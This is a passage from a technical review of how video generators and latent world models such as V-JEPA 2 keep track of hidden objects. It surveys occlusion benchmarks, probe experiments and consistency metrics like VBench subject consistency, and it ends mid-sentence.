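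One measure of success, the reappearance score, combines how often a detector finds the target after the camera returns with the detector's confidence. HunyuanWorldPlay had the highest score, 0.582 out of 1, followed by LingBot-World with 0.381. Matrix-Game 2.0 had the lowest, 0.157. A language model also graded the videos on yes-or-no questions about whether the target kept its identity, path and state while out of view. The video models' pass rates ranged from 29.6% to 57.0%.

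LTX-Video scored the 57.0% mostly by not moving the camera, and an object that never leaves the view is easy to preserve. Stable Virtual Camera, by contrast, follows camera instructions closely. On 80 clips that required the camera to turn by at least 90 degrees, it scored 92.4 out of 100 for camera control but only 0.012 for reappearance. LingBot-World scored 75.0 and 0.281 on the same clips.

The detector counts any object that fits a description, such as a candle, so a high reappearance score does not mean that the same object came back. In an experiment designed for another purpose, Chen and colleagues tested two sizes of the Wan2.2 generator on 50 clips, with and without the first frame. Without that frame, a model has no information about the particular object's appearance. Yet the larger version scored 0.53 without the frame and 0.21 with it, while the smaller version scored 0.27 without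 it and 0.36 with it. The larger model could score well without the frame by inventing an object from the prompt and continuing to show it, though that object is unrelated to the one in the reference clip.

More direct evidence about identity comes from a count of LingBot-World's failures, in which one video can appear under several headings.

| Failure | Synthetic clips (196) | Real clips (164) |
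|---|---|---|
| Object disappears | 85 | 15 |
| Identity drifts | 49 | 83 |
| Object jumps to another place | 54 | 13 |
| State resets | 5 | 2 |

Identity drift was the most common failure on the real clips, affecting about half of them if the count covers the whole set. Chen and colleagues don't distinguish between an object whose features gradually change and one that is replaced by another. In clips of dissolving or burning, it must also be hard to tell changes caused by the process from a loss of identity. That difficulty may partly explain the high count for real clips.

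### Hiding a process halfway through

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) presents StEvo-Bench, a set of 225 tasks that each start a process and then interrupt the view of it. Ordinary video generators are prompted to show a piece of cardboard or a curtain blocking the camera, or the lights going out. Models with camera control are instructed to turn the camera away and back. For example, a finger might tip the first domino in a row before a curtain drops in front of the camera and rises again.

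This design deals with the problem of LTX-Video's motionless camera. A video counts only if the action actually started the process and the interruption actually hid it. Automatic judges then check that the process continued while hidden, that nothing physically impossible happened, and that the scene stayed coherent. The video must pass all three checks to succeed. The table gives the results as percentages. The first column shows how often a model hid the scene as requested.

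| Model | Scene hidden | Process continued | Scene coherent | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 81.6 | 17.4 | 66.5 | 8.7 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 69.4 | 13.1 | 69.7 | 8.1 |
| Wan 2.2 | 46.2 | 7.7 | 58.4 | 0.9 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.2 | 4.1 | 59.1 | 0.9 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 22.2 | 1.4 | 67.1 | 0.5 |
| Genie 3 (camera control) | 84.7 | 2.9 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| HunyuanWorldPlay (camera control) | 55.4 | 0.0 | 88.2 | 0.0 |
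| LingBot-World (camera control) | 35.6 | 3.4 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| GEN3C (camera control) | 90.6 | 0.0 | 82.4 | 0.0 |

Every model succeeded in less than a tenth of its valid attempts. Most attempts failed because the process stopped while it was hidden. For example, an air mattress with an open valve stopped deflating when the lights went out. When models with camera control kept a process going, they tended not to turn the camera away as instructed. In one video, the camera tilted up to follow a rocket launch instead of turning right.

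The coherence column is the most relevant to identity. In its clearest example, a Veo 3 video begins with a showerhead fixed to a wall. The camera moves down to the water handle, and when it moves back up, a handheld showerhead on a hose has replaced the fixed one. In another Veo 3 video, a rectangular sponge goes behind an occluder and is round when it reappears.

The coherence check does not separate changes of identity from vanishing objects, sudden jumps, abrupt cuts and scenes that reset after a blackout. About a third of Veo 3's valid videos were incoherent, but this figure does not show how many of them changed an object's identity. The benchmark also follows only one main object in each scene, which gives it little opportunity to detect a swap between two similar objects.

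### Old state or different object

Suppose a burning white candle is 10 centimetres tall when it leaves the view and should be 8 centimetres tall when it returns. In one generated video, it returns still 10 centimetres tall, with the same drip of wax down its side. In another, the candle that returns is 8 centimetres tall but red. The first video keeps the right candle but doesn't update its height, while the second gets the height right but shows a different candle. Calling both errors memory failures hides this difference, and a measure that compares the returning object with its earlier appearance would even score the first video higher because its candle hasn't changed.

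StEvo-Bench separates the two failures quite well. HunyuanWorldPlay and GEN3C never continued a hidden process, yet 88.2% and 82.4% of their valid videos were coherent. They mostly returned to the scene as it had been. HunyuanWorldPlay also had the best reappearance score in MemoBench, where bringing back a recognisable object was enough. The showerhead video shows the other failure, since the object changed when it should have stayed the same.

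Keeping a more exact copy of an object's appearance should help prevent the model from replacing the object, but it may also make the model bring back the object's old state. Ma and colleagues observed this with VMem, a model with a memory of earlier views. VMem reproduced the first frame accurately but did not advance the process.

An object that returns in its old state is also weaker evidence of identity persistence than it seems, because a model could reproduce an entire earlier frame without tracking any object in it. With one candle on a table, copying the frame and tracking the candle give the same result. The results would differ if two identical candles changed places while out of view, but neither MemoBench nor StEvo-Bench focuses on that case. WROP's container tasks are closer to it, because objects move while hidden and some containers look alike.

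In a larger study, *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the old-state failure across many models. They tested 23 models on 25 families of scenes and collected 9,600 videos. In their benchmark, WRBench, an event starts, and the camera turns away and then back. If a cat on the floor was about to jump onto a bed, it should be on the bed when the camera returns. In the generated video, the cat may instead still be on the floor, appear in an unexpected place, vanish, or split into duplicates.

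Lu and colleagues score the state of a returning object only if it returns clearly enough to judge, so an object that disappears is not counted as having kept its old state. A model that loses most objects is therefore scored only on the few that come back, and its state score needs to be read alongside its return rate. When models failed, the object usually reappeared in the state it was in when the camera left it. Models handled changes that happen in place less well than changes of position. The 14-billion-parameter Wan generator had a slightly lower state score than the 1.3-billion-parameter version, 0.62 compared with 0.66.

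WRBench is less useful for assessing identity and number. It treats identity drift, like cuts, disappearances and objects that fall apart, as a sign that a video is too damaged to judge reliably. It lists duplicates as a possible failure, but none of its six main measures counts them separately.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the MemoBench results for LingBot-World, which show only 7 state resets against 132 cases of identity drift. In StEvo-Bench, the same model continued a hidden process in just 3.4% of valid videos. Different definitions may explain much of the gap. A "reset" could mean that a process went forward and then jumped back, which would exclude a process that merely stopped. It is too early to say which of the two failures is more common until benchmarks apply the same categories to the same videos.

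### One error, several possible causes

All of these tests measure behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different causes. In the case of the wrongly lifted cup, the model may never have linked the ball to the front cup. It may have made the link and lost it while the turntable rotated. Since Seedance 2.5 recreates the scene, it could also have lost the link before the new turntable began to move. Or its internal features may have encoded the right answer while the frames showed the wrong one, which only examining those features could reveal.

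When Ma and colleagues ran Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro without interrupting the view, the process advanced in 84.6% of videos, with full success in 46.2%. With the interruption, these figures were 17.4% and 12.4%. (The 12.4% doesn't match the main results, which give 8.7% and 8.1% for the two models, but the drop is large either way.) The models can evidently generate many of these processes, so the failures are not mainly due to a lack of knowledge about how, for example, a mattress deflates.

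The reason is still unknown. Ma and colleagues suspect that frames filled with cardboard or darkness are of little use to a model that relates every frame to every other. For models with camera control, they suspect the training data, much of which shows a camera moving through static scenes. Both explanations are plausible, but no one has tested them by changing only the architecture or only the data. Chen and colleagues conclude from low reappearance scores that current models lack a persistent internal representation of objects that have disappeared. That would explain the scores, but they would also be low if the models had such a representation and failed to use it.

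The fault may lie in the software that runs the model. In *Persistent Computational State*, Lin (2026) argues that the usual reading of WRBench is incomplete, and wrong for an important class of models. The software often discards a model's working state at the end of each request, assuming it can be recomputed. According to Lin, part of a world model's state cannot be. A planner that returns to an earlier viewpoint in a new request might then find a changed scene even though the model had tracked it correctly.

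This explanation applies only when a video takes more than one request. Chen and colleagues ran each model's published code on their own machines to make clips of about five seconds, so information was unlikely to be lost between requests. The failures in those clips more probably arose within the model or from its limited input, which was a single frame, a prompt and, for some models, a camera path.

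## Probes of what a predictor keeps about a hidden object

Researchers with access to a model's internal features can look for a record of a hidden object in two ways. They can compare the features the model predicts with the features of what really happens, or they can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read one fact from the features. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each feature by a fixed weight, add the results and check whether the total passes a threshold. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) notes that a linear probe tests whether information is directly accessible, while a more powerful probe may also recover information that the features hold in a less convenient form. Even if a probe finds information, the model may never use it.

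### Prediction error as a measure of surprise

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, compared predicted and actual features in V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. They gave the model *C* frames of a video, let it predict the features of the next *M* frames, and measured the error:

*S*(t) = ‖ *p*(*f*(*C* frames from time t)) − *g*(the next *M* frames) ‖₁

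Here *f* is the encoder, *p* is the predictor, *g* computes the features of the frames that actually followed, and ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute differences. They call this error "surprise", by analogy with the infant experiments.

Their main benchmark, IntPhys (also called IntPhys-2019), consists of pairs of computer-generated videos, one physically possible and one impossible. In the impossible video, an object may vanish behind a screen, change shape there, or reappear somewhere it could not have reached. A model is right about a pair if its prediction error is larger for the impossible video. V-JEPA was right about 98% of pairs, while untrained networks were close to the 50% expected by chance. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks.

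Two of their findings bear on identity. First, on another benchmark, GRASP, a version of V-JEPA did not significantly outperform untrained networks at detecting impossible changes of colour, and an exchange of colours is one form of identity swap. Second, when the largest V-JEPA judged single videos instead of pairs, it made more errors if the violation happened behind a screen than if it happened in plain view. Its error rate rose from 8.0% to 28.1% for object permanence and from 7.8% to 43.9% for objects that jumped from place to place. People also did worse with the screen.

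A score for a whole clip doesn't show what the model predicted while the object was hidden. V-JEPA did well with only two frames of context and 14 predicted frames. The model may still predict a ball that is visible in those two frames, even if it would have lost a ball that went out of sight earlier. Garrido and colleagues raise this possibility, using the example of a red ball that is visible at the start of the context and then hidden, but leave testing it to future experiments.

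Prediction error also depends on many things besides physics. Xie and Alanwar measured it for V-JEPA 2 on videos of magic tricks, in which an object leaves a closed hand. The error varied with the amount of motion in the video and did not distinguish the moments viewers had rated as surprising.

### A choice between two worlds

Xie and Alanwar therefore built a test, which they call a belief probe, that examines only the model's prediction for the hidden region. It works as follows:

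1. They render two clips of a ball moving along a row at constant speed. The clips are identical up to a certain frame. After it, the ball continues in the "present" clip and is missing from the "absent" clip, and nothing else differs.
2. They give V-JEPA 2's encoder a 32-frame window, just over four seconds long, that starts four frames before the clips diverge. From the moment they diverge, they leave out every patch in the band along which the ball moves. The remaining input is the same for both clips.
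3. The predictor estimates the features of the missing patches.
4. The encoder separately processes each complete clip, which provides reference features for the same patches.
5. They check which reference the prediction is closer to around the ball's expected position.

V-JEPA 2 is frozen, meaning its weights don't change during the test. In the main version, Xie and Alanwar hide the ball by withholding patches, so nothing in the picture covers it. Other versions use an opaque box.

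Each test has 60 scenes, one for each combination of four ball sizes, three numbers of moving distractors and five random seeds. P(present) is the share of scenes in which the prediction is closer to the clip with the ball, not a probability that the model assigns to the ball being present.

A two-way choice does not show how close the decision was, so Xie and Alanwar also calculate a signed distance:

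*e* = (‖*ẑ* − *z*(absent)‖₁ − ‖*ẑ* − *z*(present)‖₁) / ‖*z*(present) − *z*(absent)‖₁

The prediction is *ẑ*, and the two *z* terms are the references. If the references are 10 units apart and the prediction is 6 units from "present" and 7 from "absent", then *e* = (7 − 6)/10 = +0.1. A positive *e* means the prediction is closer to the clip with the ball, and zero means it is equally far from both.

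A model with no memory would probably fill the hidden band with background, which looks like the absent clip, so it would not score 50% on this test. Xie and Alanwar therefore compare the results with control scenes. In the never-rendered control, no ball appears, but they withhold the same patches. In the exit control, a ball leaves the frame at the moment the hiding starts. The exit control tests whether the model has kept the ball's position or only predicts a ball somewhere because one was just in view.

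### How quickly the ball disappears from the prediction

Xie and Alanwar tested three sizes of V-JEPA 2 (ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g, from smallest to largest). The table gives P(present) by seconds since the ball was last visible.

| Ball | Model | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 0.80 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | ViT-L | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Moving | ViT-H | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
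| Moving | ViT-g | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Never rendered (moving test) | ViT-H | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stationary | ViT-L | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Stationary | ViT-H | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Stationary | ViT-g | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Never rendered (stationary test) | ViT-H | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

All three models lose the moving ball almost at once. ViT-H falls from 0.92 to 0.00 in a single step of 0.27 seconds. It does better with a stationary ball, which it keeps in 41% of scenes on average from 0.53 seconds onwards, compared with 16% for ViT-L and 13% for ViT-g. All three do worse than copying the features of the last visible frames, which would keep the stationary ball in 97% to 98% of scenes.

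Misjudging where the ball has gone does not fully explain the models' errors. Xie and Alanwar also added a third reference, in which the ball stops where it was last visible. If ViT-H had kept the ball but failed to update its location, its prediction for the moving ball should usually have been closest to this reference. Instead, from 0.8 seconds onwards, the prediction was closest to the world without a ball in 60% to 97% of scenes.

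The size of the ball made almost no difference. ViT-H kept a moving ball in 1% to 3% of scenes from 0.53 seconds onwards, whether the ball's radius was 4 pixels or 32, a 64-fold difference in area. The model therefore does not seem to lose the ball because it fills too little of the frame.

In a more informative test, Xie and Alanwar left the band visible in the last four frames of the window, so that the ball reappeared. A model that used both appearances to track the ball should have predicted it throughout the gap. For ViT-H, P(present) rose only in the hidden step next to the reappearance, from 0.00 to 0.15. Xie and Alanwar conclude that the predictor fills a hidden region mainly from neighbouring patches.

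### The exception and the remaining trace

V-JEPA 2 is trained with about 90% of each clip hidden, usually in blocks that stay hidden in every frame. This test leaves most of the frame visible, so the predictor can fill the band from the background around it. Xie and Alanwar also tried conditions closer to training. They hid the block ahead of the ball in every frame, let the ball approach it in view for 2.1 seconds, and hid a random 90% of the remaining context. With ViT-H, P(present) then stayed between 0.87 and 1.00 for 1.1 seconds before dropping to 0.27. The other two models still lost the ball within 0.3 seconds.

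This exception limits the main result, because ViT-H can use a ball's earlier motion, at least when it has little other information. Xie and Alanwar hypothesize that the released model learned to rely on patches from the same instant because these are usually available in training. Some of their results are evidence against this, since further training with the same kind of mask taught models to retain information about a moving ball for longer.

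Even in the main test, some trace of the ball remains in the prediction. ViT-H's signed distance moves only from +0.014 to −0.030 as P(present) falls from 0.92 to 0.00, so a small shift reverses nearly every decision. At 0.27 seconds, the control in which the ball was never rendered is at −0.094, well below the value for a ball that was there.

Xie and Alanwar measured this remaining trace on a scale where 0 is the world without the ball and 1 is the world with it. After 0.53 seconds, ViT-H's prediction was at 0.43, compared with 0.14 for the never-rendered control and 0.87 for a copy of the last view. After 2.93 seconds, the prediction was still at 0.33. The exit control stayed within 0.03 of the never-rendered control, so the trace depends on the hidden ball's position, not just on a ball having been in the scene.

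A program that uses V-JEPA 2's predictions could in principle recover such a trace, but it would have to learn how the predictor encodes the trace, because the prediction as a whole looks more like an empty band. Whether the predictor counts as "keeping" the ball therefore depends partly on how much the program is allowed to learn about that encoding.

### A box whose contents the encoder retains

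The difference between holding information and using it is clearest in scenes where an opaque box closes over the ball, then either moves along the row or stays in place. Xie and Alanwar trained a linear probe on the encoder's features for the closed, moving box. The probe detected whether a ball was inside with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00 throughout the 3.5 seconds after the box closed.

They then tested the predictor on matching scenes in which the box opens. When a moving box had been closed for 0.53 seconds, P(present) at the opening was 0.05, and after two seconds it was 0.00. To make the comparison fair, they also applied a linear probe trained on the encoder's features to the predictor's output. It detected the ball in 2% of scenes after 0.53 seconds and in none after longer delays. The model's features therefore contain information about whether the ball is in the box, but the predictor's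 output hardly ever represents the ball the way the encoder represents a visible one.

However, the encoder's result is not evidence of long-term memory, because the encoder processes all the frames of the window together, including those in which the ball enters the box. If the box stayed closed until those frames had left the window, the encoder would have no information about the hidden ball. The encoder also does worse in some tests. When Xie and Alanwar added a coin to videos of real hands, a probe could detect the coin with an accuracy of 0.75 to 0.89 while the palm was open, but only 0.56 to 0.59 once the hand had closed.

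*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) also found that useful information weakens before it reaches the prediction. On IntPhys, a V-JEPA 2 predictor scored higher when it used the encoder's middle layers than when it used the final ones. The paper suggests that the final layers serve the training objective, which may not require keeping information about individual objects.

### Pixel and token predictors

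Xie and Alanwar adapted the test for VideoMAE by comparing its reconstruction of the hidden patches with the real patches from each world. The large version kept a ball with a radius of 32 pixels for 0.3 seconds and smaller balls for less time. The base versions kept almost nothing.

Cosmos-Predict1-4B predicts video as discrete codes, so Xie and Alanwar tested it by comparing probabilities. They gave it the codes of a clip up to the moment the box opens, then calculated how much more probable the codes for a box with a ball were under the model than the codes for an empty box. To measure memory, they subtracted the same quantity for a control scene. The results are in nats (natural logarithm units), and each nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

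| Box | Time closed | Compared with a box that never held a ball | Compared with a ball that left the frame | Scenes above the exit control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 | 97% |
| Stationary | 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 | 87% |
| Moving | 1.07 s | +20.1 | −2.7 | 53% |
| Moving | 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 | 23% |

Cosmos predicts a ball in a box that has stayed put. If the box has moved, Cosmos predicts a ball in it more strongly than in a box that never held one. But in the exit control, a ball that left the frame strengthens this prediction at least as much as a ball inside the box. After seeing a ball, Cosmos predicts one somewhere in the scene, but it does not link the ball to the box that carried it away.

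V-JEPA 2 also fails on the carried ball, despite its very different design. Piaget's container test requires the same ability. Xie and Alanwar cannot explain why the moving-box values for Cosmos are negative rather than close to zero. They also ran Cosmos below its training resolution, using their own version of its code, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size.

### What further training changed

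Latent prediction does not rule out keeping hidden objects, because further training greatly improved V-JEPA 2's results. Xie and Alanwar trained the ViT-L encoder and predictor for another 16,000 steps on natural video, with the same kind of mask as before. The model then kept a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but still lost a stationary one in most scenes. They don't know which difference between their procedure and the original training caused the improvement.

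Xie and Alanwar trained the ViT-H predictor on natural video with a new mixture of masks, many of which hid part of the frame from a random moment until the end. After this training, P(present) for the moving ball stayed above one half for 1.1 seconds. However, when they included the stopped ball as a third option, the prediction at 0.8 seconds was closest to it in 77% of scenes, so in most scenes the model predicted that the ball still existed but not that it had kept moving.

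Neither of these procedures reliably trained the predictor to predict that a ball stays in its box, but 3,000 steps of training on synthetic container scenes did. In these scenes, balls entered boxes, missed them or left the frame, and the boxes later opened. After this training, the ViT-H predictor's P(present) at the opening rose to 1.00 for both moving and stationary boxes, even after 2.93 seconds. It stayed between 0.00 and 0.02 in the controls, so the predictor had not simply learned to predict a ball in every box.

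The perfect score is less impressive because the training scenes came from the same renderer as the test. PWM-WROP has the same weakness, since it was trained and tested on clips from the same programs. When Xie and Alanwar placed the containers over backgrounds from natural video, P(present) was 0.85 to 0.97. The new expectation was also rigid. In the test without a box, the predictor favoured a hidden ball for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap even when the final frames showed that the ball was gone.

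The experiments with real hands show how easily training can teach a shortcut. The predictor first learned from clips in which the hand closed with a coin inside and clips that never had a coin. It then predicted a coin even when someone had removed it before the hand closed, so in effect it had learned that a hand that once held a coin will reveal one. When Xie and Alanwar added clips with removed coins and container scenes, and trained the encoder as well, the model separated all three cases. The tests used only twelve events, eight held out from one dataset and four involving people who did not appear in training. Only five of the twelve had a version in which the coin was removed.

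### Why a higher IntPhys score is weak evidence

Container training also raised ViT-H's score on IntPhys-2019 from 84.2% to 93.3%. To test whether the model improved because it had learned that hidden objects persist, Xie and Alanwar trained the predictor on three other sets of scenes from the same renderer, without the masks that teach it what a box contains. In one set objects moved normally, in another nothing moved, and in the third every object jumped to a random position in every frame, so the predictor could not follow an object from one frame to the next.

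The table compares the benchmark scores with the results of the belief probe. Xie and Alanwar calculated the benchmark scores in two ways. One always uses two frames of context, and the other takes the smallest error over several lengths of context.

| Training of ViT-H | IntPhys, two frames | IntPhys, smallest error | P(present), moving ball at 1.07 s | P(present), ball in closed box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
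| None (released model) | 84.2% | 70.0% | 0.03 | 0.00–0.17 |
| Containers | 93.3% | 91.4% | not reported | 1.00 |
| Moving objects | 94.3% | 93.3% | 0.88 | 0.00–0.30 |
| Still objects | 93.8% | 90.6% | 0.18 | 0.00–0.30 |
| Randomly jumping objects | 88.7% | 91.0% | 0.58 | 0.00–0.30 |

Training without container masks raised the benchmark score just as much as training with them, but the models trained without them did not retain information about a ball in a closed box. With two frames of context, the model trained on moving objects and the one trained on still objects scored almost the same, though one retained information about a hidden moving ball far better than the other. Even training on randomly jumping objects raised the score by 4.5 points. Such scenes cannot teach a model to follow an object, so at least part of the gain must have another cause. One possibility is that training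 on any simple computer-generated scenes makes the benchmark's videos easier to predict.

The scores can also move in opposite directions. The models that learned to distinguish the three coin cases fell to 27.2% and 30.6% on IntPhys, well below chance.

This is good evidence against treating a gain on IntPhys as a gain in permanence, but it applies most directly to these models. The released ViT-H scores 70.0% on Xie and Alanwar's version of the benchmark under the smallest-error rule, whereas other researchers report 87% to 98% for V-JEPA models. Xie and Alanwar also cannot explain why the released ViT-L and ViT-g score only 61.4% and 54.2% with two frames of context. Because their result depends so much on the scoring rule, it might partly reflect their implementation.

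### A harder benchmark

High scores on IntPhys also don't carry over to more realistic scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced 1,416 videos with detailed backgrounds, moving cameras and longer occlusions. Each scene has two possible and two impossible videos. For example, a ball rolling straight on is possible on a clear path but impossible if a brick blocks the way. This prevents a model from succeeding just because one kind of motion is easier to predict. The table gives percentages for the best of several runs, where chance is 50%.

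| Model | IntPhys-2019 | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Humans | not reported | 96.4 |

Bordes and colleagues suggest that greater demands on short-term memory explain part of the drop. Realistic lighting, textures and camera motion could also explain it, and the benchmark changes all of these together. Container training did not help. Xie and Alanwar measured 52.8% to 54.0% before it and 51.2% to 54.2% after.

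The benchmark's closest test of identity is its immutability condition, which covers whether objects keep their shape and structure. V-JEPA 2 scored 55.8% with a fixed camera and 58.7% with a moving one. Even a perfect score would show only that the model notices when an object changes, not that it can tell two unchanged objects apart.

Poor vision is unlikely to be the main problem. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) trained linear probes on the features that the largest V-JEPA 2 model produces for IntPhys 2 videos. The probes identified which of four appearances a scene had with about 98% accuracy, but separated possible from impossible events with only about 58% accuracy. The paper cautions that the two tasks do not measure information on a common scale.

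### What diffusion models hold but may not draw

The same methods can test whether a generator tracks the ball correctly but still draws the wrong cup. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for physical information in three diffusion models, Wan, LTX and CogVideoX. A diffusion model has no ready-made internal state for an existing clip, so they ran the generation process backwards, from a benchmark clip to noise, and recorded the features along the way. They then trained linear probes on these features to separate possible clips from impossible ones.

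Across the IntPhys and InfLevel benchmarks, the probes averaged 81.3% accuracy on Wan's features and 71.4% on those of the ViT-L version of V-JEPA 2. These figures aren't comparable with the IntPhys scores above, because the probes were trained on labelled examples and classified each clip on its own. The probes did no better than chance on the compressed video that the diffusion models receive as input, so the networks themselves must have made the information accessible. Wan's advantage did not extend to IntPhys 2, where all the models scored between about 55% and 68%.

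These results show whether a model recognizes an impossible event after receiving the whole clip. If a screen drops and the ball is gone, the input includes the frames with the empty space. The belief probe instead withholds the region where the ball should be, so the predictor has to fill in the ball from earlier frames. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

A probe may also read information that has little influence on the video. In Wan, the most accurate probe used block 22 of 30, but adding noise to blocks 3 to 5 reduced the plausibility of generated videos most, as measured by the probes. Esmati and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. The probe accuracies also come from benchmark clips, not from videos the models had just got wrong. To show that Seedance 2.5 had the right cup in its features, a researcher would need to read those features while the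 model was generating the turntable video.

### A probe for which ball it is

The belief probe tests whether there is a ball in the hidden region, not which ball it is. Every scene contains at most one ball, so a predictor can pass by expecting some ball in the right place. After container training, it can get a perfect score by expecting a ball to come out whenever a ball went in. Xie and Alanwar also did not test V-JEPA 2-AC, the version that robots use for planning. It has a different predictor but the same frozen encoder, so their findings about the encoder are more likely to apply to it than their findings about the predictor.

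A version for two objects could start with a red ball and a blue ball that go into two identical boxes. The boxes change places in full view and then open. One reference clip shows each ball in the box that carried it, and the other shows the balls exchanged. Both clips have two balls in the same two places, so knowing that the balls exist and where there are balls does not help. The signed distance becomes:

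*e*(which) = (‖*ẑ* − *z*(exchanged)‖₁ − ‖*ẑ* − *z*(correct)‖₁) / ‖*z*(correct) − *z*(exchanged)‖₁

Such a probe would need several safeguards:

- **Different balls, identical boxes.** If the balls looked the same, so would the two reference clips, and the formula would divide by zero. Boxes that looked different would make the test easier, as the marks do in WROP's labelled-box task.
- **References that the encoder can tell apart.** A linear probe should confirm this first. Otherwise a failure could mean that the encoder barely registers the difference between the balls.
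- **Mirrored scenes.** Each scene needs a partner in which the balls start in each other's boxes and everything else is the same. A predictor with no record of the contents would make the same prediction for both scenes and be right about only one, so its score would be 50%.
- **Trials with and without an exchange of boxes.** In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026), most of the models, which answer questions about videos in words, were nearly perfect when the cups stayed still. Their accuracy fell sharply after a single swap. Still boxes alone would therefore make a model look better than it is.
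- **References with two balls of the same colour.** A predictor might expect red in both boxes, and a choice between only two clips would conceal this duplication.

Colour may be a poor way to tell objects apart in a probe. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a test in which an object in view suddenly changes colour or jumps to another place. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) applied the test to two small world models, and in all three tasks the prediction error rose more after a jump than after a colour change. For one model in one task, the rise was 7.5 times as large after a jump. If two hidden balls reappear in the expected places with their colours swapped, the frames contain two colour changes and no visible jump. A model that reacts weakly to colour could miss the swap, so a probe should also use balls that differ in shape or pattern.

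As of October 2026, no one appears to have published such a probe of a frozen video predictor. The closest test, in *iSEE* (2026), checks whether the slot that described an object before an occlusion still describes it afterwards. This test requires a model with a separate slot for each object, whereas V-JEPA 2 spreads its information over patches of video.

A two-object probe would also need a system known to pass it, because otherwise a low score might come from a fault in the test. An object tracker could be that system. *Ask About the Right Moment* (2026) uses one to answer questions about shuffled cups. A vision-language model identifies the object at a moment when its identity is visible, and the tracker follows it to the end of the video. In the two-object probe, tracking both boxes and recording which ball went into each would identify the correct reference clip in every scene.

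## Consistency scores and the identity errors they miss

Automatic scores need only the finished video, so benchmarks can apply them to any model and to thousands of clips. Probes need access to a model's features, and human raters are slow. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced a score called subject consistency, which later benchmarks have adopted. It is meant to measure whether a subject, such as a cow, remains the same cow throughout a video.

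The score relies on DINO, a network that turns an image into a vector of features. Huang and colleagues chose DINO because its training does not teach it to disregard differences between members of a category, so two different cows should get noticeably different features. For a video of *T* frames, the score is:

*S* = 1/(*T* − 1) × Σ ½ (*d*(1)·*d*(t) + *d*(t−1)·*d*(t)), summed from t = 2 to *T*

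Here *d*(t) is the feature vector of frame t, scaled to length 1. Each dot product is then a cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The formula compares each frame from the second onward with the first frame and with the frame just before it, then averages the results. The vectors describe whole frames, so the background and any other objects also affect the score.

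### What a change or a swap costs

Suppose a cup turns into a slightly different cup halfway through an 81-frame clip and stays that way, and that this lowers the similarity between any frame before the change and any frame after it by 0.05. Of the 80 frames that enter the average, 40 come after the change, and each loses 0.05 in similarity to the first frame. The average loss is 0.025, which the factor of ½ reduces to 0.0125. Similarity to the previous frame falls only once, at the change, which adds another 0.0003. The score therefore drops by about 0.013, or 1.3 points on a 100-point scale.

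Ordinary motion can lower the score more than the changed cup does. If the camera drifts sideways and similarity to the first frame falls steadily by 0.2 over the same clip, the score drops by about 0.05, four times as much.

A swap usually lowers the score less than a change does, because the same objects remain in the picture. If two identical cups exchange identities, the frames are the same as they would be without the swap, so the score doesn't change. If one of the cups has a small chip and the swap lowers whole-frame similarity by 0.002, the score drops by 0.0005.

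The score can even be higher for a video with an identity error than for a correct one. Suppose a video begins with a red ball in the left of two identical open boxes and a blue ball in the right one. The boxes close, swap places and open again, so the red ball should now be on the right. If a model leaves each ball on its original side, its last frame looks just like the first, and is therefore more similar to it than the last frame of a correct video would be.

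Huang and colleagues checked their scores against the judgments of people who compared pairs of videos on one quality at a time, and found a strong correlation. That correlation is with how often each model's videos win these comparisons, so a score can rank models correctly and still miss an identity swap in a particular video.

### Near-static video

A video that repeats a single frame gets a perfect consistency score of 1. Huang and colleagues noticed that this gave an unfair advantage to models that produced static videos even when the prompt described movement. They therefore added a measure called dynamic degree, the share of a model's videos that contain clear motion. To calculate it, they estimate how far each pixel moves between frames and average the largest 5% of these movements. Because dynamic degree is a separate number, anyone who reads only the consistency score will still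 prefer the static model.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, put the penalty into the score itself. Their benchmark tests 14 world models on videos of two-armed robots, and its subject consistency is:

*S*(adjusted) = *S* × min(1, *D*/*γ*)

*D* is the individual video's dynamic degree, between 0 and 1, and *γ* is a threshold. If *γ* is 0.5, for example, the score of a nearly static video with *S* = 0.99 and *D* = 0.1 falls to about 0.20. The score of a video with more motion, with *S* = 0.90 and *D* = 0.6, stays at 0.90.

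The penalty removes the reward for standing still, but it doesn't make the score more sensitive to swaps. Objects have to move to change places, so a video with a swap will often exceed the threshold and avoid the penalty. *D* also doesn't depend on what is moving, so a video can count as dynamic when the robot's arm moves but the objects on the table stay frozen.

### Scoring each object separately

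Zhang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation*, score individual objects instead of whole frames. Their method, DynSC-Eval, works as follows:

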